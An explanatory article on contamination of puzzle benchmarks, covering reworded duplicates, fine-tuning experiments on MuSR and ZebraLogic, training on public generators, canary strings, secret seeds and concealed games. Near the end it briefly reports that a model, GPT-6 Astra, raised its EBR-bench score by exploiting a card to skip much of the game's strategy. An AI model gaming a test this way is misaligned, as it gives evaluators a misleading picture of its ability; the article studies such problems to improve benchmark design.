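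To find reworded copies, the researchers used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Among pairs of programming problems with a similarity above 0.8, 60–85% were duplicates. A language model then judged the closest pairs. Embedding 260 GB of text took about two days on eight GPUs. At that speed, embedding Olmo 3's six terabytes of pretraining data would take about a month and a half, which would be feasible for a large developer.

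Filtering training data by similarity is less reliable for puzzles. For ZebraLogic, most of the close matches were much easier zebra puzzles, so a similarity threshold would remove many harmless ones. It might also miss a copy of a benchmark puzzle whose details had been changed to, for example, bakers and violins.

Authors can release a program that puts their puzzles into a standard form, so that developers can recognise relabelled copies. If the puzzles are private, they can instead publish hashes of the standard forms, which let developers check for matches without seeing the puzzles. Publishing hashes works only if developers can extract the puzzle from the surrounding text, and if there are too many possible puzzles for anyone to hash them all.

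### What training on reworded puzzles does

Training on reworded puzzles had very different effects on two benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on material based on half of each benchmark, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested the model on both halves.

For MuSR, they used 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. A program had written each story from a tree of facts, so they could produce a new story from the same tree or change facts that did not affect the answer. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, as much as with the exact copies described earlier.

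The model's gain on the half it had not trained on can't come from stored answers. The model may have learned how these mysteries work, since the stories are built from the suspects' means, motive and opportunity, plus some suspicious details. Fine-tuning on texts that only resembled the mysteries hardly changed the score.

The model scored 36.9% on ZebraLogic before fine-tuning, and rewording removed almost all of the gain from fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

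| Training material | Half used for training | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Clues shuffled, then paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 |
| Clues shuffled, names replaced | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| All three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 |

The researchers suggest that combining the changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the test. That could explain the last row, but paraphrasing alone also did little. Another possible reason is that solving a large logic grid takes a long chain of deductions, which is hard even for a model that knows how such puzzles work.

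The ZebraLogic result has two weaknesses. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of these puzzles, so many in the "other half" were not new to it. The model's score also fell to 22.9% when the researchers fine-tuned it on the most similar texts from its own training data. Fine-tuning can evidently harm the model, so the reworded puzzles may have helped it even as the fine-tuning harmed it. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to fine-tune the model on unrelated puzzles with solutions in the same style.

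They also tested a smaller amount by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR stories, four for each mystery in one half of the set. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the stories. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without the stories got worse. The researchers call this amount realistic, but they estimated it from Python exercises, and the right figure for puzzles could be much higher or lower.

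### What a control benchmark can show

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend checking whether a gain is narrow by testing the model on a second benchmark from the same field. If only the first score rises, the model has probably learned something specific to that benchmark.

This works only if the second score could have risen. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective stories that served as the control for MuSR. The control for ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge, had a different problem. The model scored about 50% on its science questions, which left room for improvement, but there is no reason to expect practice on logic grids to help with them, so we learn little from the unchanged score.

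The best of the three controls was HumanEval, which was paired with MBPP and also tests Python programming. After training on reworded MBPP exercises, the model's HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on the unseen half of MBPP. Because the only control that was both relevant and sensitive showed transfer, the evidence that semantic duplicates produce only narrow gains is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

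For a logic-grid benchmark, a better control would be another kind of deduction puzzle from an unrelated generator, on which the model scores between 30% and 70%. Even then, a rise in both scores could mean both benchmarks had leaked.

### Generators become training environments

Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 puzzle generators and verifiers. It was built mainly for reinforcement learning, in which the verifiers score the model's attempts. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that generating puzzles removes concerns about memorisation because no two instances are identical.

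When a generator has enough possible instances, a model is unlikely to have stored the answer to a given one, but it can still practise the method. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write generators and verifiers for training. In one example, the model being trained has to find the path with the lowest total weight from the top left to the bottom right of a grid, moving only right or down.

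| Grid | Cheapest total on reaching each cell |
|---|---|
| 2, 7, 3, 1 | 2, 9, 12, 13 |
| 5, 1, 8, 4 | 7, 8, 16, 17 |
| 3, 6, 2, 9 | 10, 14, 16, 25 |
| 1, 4, 7, 2 | 11, 15, 22, 24 |

Each total is the cell's own number plus the smaller of the totals above it and to its left, so the answer is 24. There are about 1.9 quadrillion such four-by-four grids, so a new one is almost certainly not in the training data. But a model that has practised on a few thousand others only has to repeat the same procedure of 15 additions. A new instance from a public generator therefore tests how well the model does a task it may have practised.

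Public benchmarks can also be used as training data. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained models on 1,575 of the 2,100 SATBench puzzles, which are stories made from logical formulas, and tested them on the other 525. The models could write programs that call conventional solvers. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost slightly more than 1. The model earned another point if its program encoded the formula behind the story. Sun and Meel could check this because SATBench records which variable each part of the story stands for. Careful documentation makes a benchmark easier to audit, but also more useful for training.

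Qwen3.5-9B's score on SATBench rose from 14.1% to 97.2% after training. The starting score mostly reflects formatting, since the grading program could read fewer than 20% of the model's answers. The model scored 70.0% after training on 1,260 worked examples of other logic problems, so training on SATBench itself added about 27 points. The table compares the model's SATBench scores with its scores on Enigmata, a collection of 36 other puzzle types.

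| Model | SATBench | Enigmata |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 14.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after SAT-RL | 97.2% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0% | 70.9% |

On SATBench, the trained model beats both commercial models, but on Enigmata it trails them by 11 to 13 points. Someone who saw only the SATBench scores would get the ranking wrong. Sun and Meel state exactly what they trained on, so their readers can allow for it. The problem is worse when a developer trains on a public generator without saying so.

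### Does puzzle practice build general skill?

The same results also support training on puzzles. Qwen3.5-9B gained 26 points on Enigmata without training on that benchmark, and it improved in all seven categories. Much of this gain probably came from learning to turn a puzzle into a program and call a solver, which is a useful skill but not the one that a test of reasoning in text is meant to measure. The model had little room to improve on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where it answered correctly in 208 of 240 attempts before training and 212 after.

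Stojanovski and colleagues report more mixed results for Reasoning Gym. After a small Qwen model practised algorithmic puzzles, its algebra score rose from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Practice on games also raised the algebra score, to 46%, but scores on ARC, a test of inferring the rule behind coloured grids, fell slightly. The initial geometry score of 1% suggests that the model had trouble formatting its answers as required, so learning the format may account for some of the gains.

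Their tests on outside benchmarks are more informative. Practice on generated mathematics tasks raised two models' scores on GSM8K by half a point, well within the margin of error. On MATH, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points and a Llama model only 1.1. A general improvement in reasoning should have helped both models. Qwen may instead have already learned much of this material, and the practice may have helped it use what it knew. A related Qwen model had trained on MATH problems.

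The best evidence for general skill comes from training on many types of puzzle. He and colleagues kept 418 of the puzzle environments that Claude had written and trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 16,000 instances. The model's score rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 9.8% to 14.0% on AIME 2024, although the training included no problems collected for mathematics. It also gained 9 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had drawn some of their topics from its problems. Using more types of puzzle produced better results when the total number of instances was held constant.

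Training on one type of puzzle can also help with related ones, as the Knights and Knaves experiments showed, so not every gain from puzzle training is cheating. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may now aim to cover every common task in training, in which case narrow learning could still be useful. They reply that developers should say openly if this is their aim, and that covering common tasks well may not mean a model can handle new ones.

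Benchmark authors face a practical difficulty because some models have been trained on a given puzzle type and others haven't. Developers could help by listing the public generators they used for training, as *Apriel-Reasoner* does for its puzzle tasks. Without such a list, an author should assume that a strong model has been trained on every puzzle type that has a popular public generator.

### Comparing the protective measures

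The measures that stop copying often do nothing about practice.

| Measure | Prevents copied answers? | Prevents practice on the same task? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private seeds, public generator | Yes, if nobody can guess the seeds | No | Outsiders can't rebuild the test |
| Private generator, public rules | Yes | Partly, since others can write a similar generator | Outsiders can't look for errors in the code |
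| New rules in each edition | Until the edition leaks | Until others copy the rules | Design work, and scores that are hard to compare |
| Marker string in released files | Only if developers filter for it | No | Almost none |
| Puzzles without published solutions | Only accidental copying | No | Dependence on what other people post |
| Concealed game | Yes | Mostly | Readers can't judge the puzzles |

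A private seed has to be long and random. If the author used a seed between 1 and 1,000, anyone with the generator could produce every possible test in minutes. The author can also publish a hash of the seed before testing any models. When the author later reveals the seed, readers can check it against the hash and rebuild the test, which shows that the author did not change the puzzles after seeing the results.

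No measure in the table fully protects the puzzles, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. Keeping the answers private still helps, but a developer with a solver could compute them.

### Marker strings

A marker string, also called a canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that authors put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. BIG-bench introduced one, and many other benchmarks copied the idea.

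*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have reproduced the BIG-bench canary string. Google confirmed that it does not filter on such strings and uses other methods to remove benchmark questions. A model that can recite the string has trained on some page that contains it, but that page need not include any test items, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation. The string therefore does not support the inference in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

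The recitations show that developers don't reliably remove marked text. Marker strings are still worth adding because doing so takes almost no effort, but they can't help once someone copies a puzzle without the marker, rewords it or generates similar ones.

### Puzzles whose solutions are rarely online

The 300 test puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* come from the Japanese community site puzz.link, whose users consider it rude to post solutions, so the answers are probably not in models' training data.

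This is a reasonable argument against accidental contamination, but developers could still train on the test puzzles deliberately, and the project makes that easier. Its Python package includes the test puzzles, which belong to a dataset of 62,231 puzzles with step-by-step solutions. The paper recommends this dataset for reinforcement learning. The program that found the solutions is also public, so a developer could use it to solve any other puzzle from the site.

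In results from March 2026, which predate the newest models, the best models solved about 27% of the puzzles in a single answer. With tools for making moves and checking them against the rules, GPT-5.2 solved 56% of a smaller set. The best success rate on Sudoku, by far the best-known puzzle in the set, was 33%, while GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of a less famous type, Norinori. Familiarity with a puzzle type evidently doesn't guarantee success, although the types differ in difficulty and there were only 15 puzzles of each.

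To keep this protection, an author should publish the verifier but withhold the test solutions, and should remove the test puzzles and their rotated or reflected copies from any training set before selling or sharing it.

### Concealing the whole game

*Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, withholds the most information. To prevent developers from preparing for the benchmark, Epoch AI does not currently publish the game's name, the prompt, any example positions or the models' answers. It does say that the 100 puzzles come from a variant of a well-known game and ask for the single best move. A program played random games to the middle and kept positions with exactly one best move.

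Keeping the game secret makes it hard for developers to train for it, but readers then can't check how unusual the variant is, whether its rules are clear, or whether the listed move is the only best one. If the variant is close to the well-known original, a model might score well using familiar methods, and outsiders wouldn't know. A high score is therefore hard to interpret, although the benchmark can still be useful for comparing models.

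Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) shows how openness can help. It has almost the same design, but the game and the generator are public. In October 2026 an outside firm, Generality Labs, approved the benchmark after an audit that found several faults. Some Claude models often ran out of tokens before answering, the language model that extracted the answers made a few mistakes, and Epoch AI had not documented the differences between versions. Epoch AI already knew about some of these problems but not others. Epoch AI also admitted that it could no longer verify which version of the chess engine had created the puzzles.

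Five human players also tried samples of the chess puzzles, and the two best each solved 75%. These scores help check the answer key, because players would be unlikely to do so well if many of its answers were wrong. Human testers could check the answer key for a secret game in the same way if they agreed not to reveal the game.

### Letting outsiders check a secret test

Benchmark authors can keep puzzles hidden from the public and still let selected outsiders check the testing. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, certifies models' scores on hidden puzzle sets, has an academic panel audit the testing process, and publishes its testing policy.

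An audit of the testing process can miss errors in the puzzles. A panel might confirm that all models received the same prompt without noticing that a puzzle has two solutions. A secret benchmark therefore needs at least one outside reviewer who can see the puzzles, run a separate solver on them and report how many errors they found. The reviewer should also be able to publish criticism without the author's approval.

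Authors can also release a test once it has served its purpose. This lets others look for errors but makes later scores harder to trust, so those scores should carry a warning. EnigmaEval, a benchmark from Scale AI, draws on puzzle hunts such as the MIT Mystery Hunt. According to Epoch AI, its leaderboard has a contamination warning beside most scores because Scale tested those models after the benchmark came out.

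### Testing whether a new edition helps

Authors who release a new edition of a benchmark should check that training on the old edition doesn't improve scores on the new one. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) proposes two measures. Fidelity is how closely a model's results on the updated questions match its results on the originals. Contamination resistance is how consistently a model gets the same updated questions right and wrong before and after training on the originals.

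Leaving a benchmark unchanged gives perfect fidelity, but resistance may be poor. For puzzles with new rules, resistance is the more useful measure, because the author may want the new puzzles to be harder and low fidelity is then not necessarily a fault. To measure resistance, the author can record a small open model's results on the new edition, fine-tune the model on the old edition with solutions, and test it on the new edition again.

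The author should also fine-tune a second copy of the model on unrelated puzzles, because some results will change by chance or because of the fine-tuning itself, as the fall in Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score shows. If the first copy gains 15 points on the new edition and the second gains 2, training on the old puzzles is helping, and the new rules are probably more similar to the old ones than they look.

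There seem to be no comparable experiments on secret seeds or concealed games. The case for keeping seeds and games secret rests mainly on the plausible argument that people can't train on material they don't have.

### Fresh puzzles and comparable scores

Every new edition makes progress harder to track. Suppose a model solves 60% of 100 puzzles, and a newer model solves 68% of 100 fresh ones. Even if the two sets are equally difficult on average, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so the newer model may be no better. With 1,000 puzzles in each edition, the margin falls to about 4 points. An author with a fast generator can produce that many, but running expensive models on them may cost too much.

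The most direct solution is to run old models on the new edition. Epoch AI did this for version 2 of its chess benchmark, which changed how models submit their answers. It re-ran every model it could and stopped showing the old scores, which were similar but not exactly comparable. Re-running models gets harder over time because developers withdraw old ones.

A cheaper option is to run only a few models on both versions. In September 2026, Epoch AI banned a card from its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test based on an obscure board game. GPT-6 Astra's score had jumped because it exploited the card to avoid much of the game's strategy. Several other models scored about the same with and without the card, so Epoch AI kept most of the older scores.

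That seems reasonable, but a few comparisons can't rule out a small effect on the models Epoch AI didn't test again. Epoch AI also changed the rule in response to one model's success with a card that the best human player had used too. It decided that the card made the game a poor test of learning, but it still plans to run new models both with and without the ban. Reporting both scores is good practice whenever an author changes a rule after seeing results.

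An author can get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by generating 1,000 puzzles in one batch, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. Outsiders can then look for errors in the published half. If a later model scores 70% on the published half and 60% on the private half, it has probably trained on the published puzzles, because the gap is larger than the margin of error of about 6 points. Training on other puzzles from the same generator would raise both scores equally, so detecting it requires a control set of puzzles with different rules.
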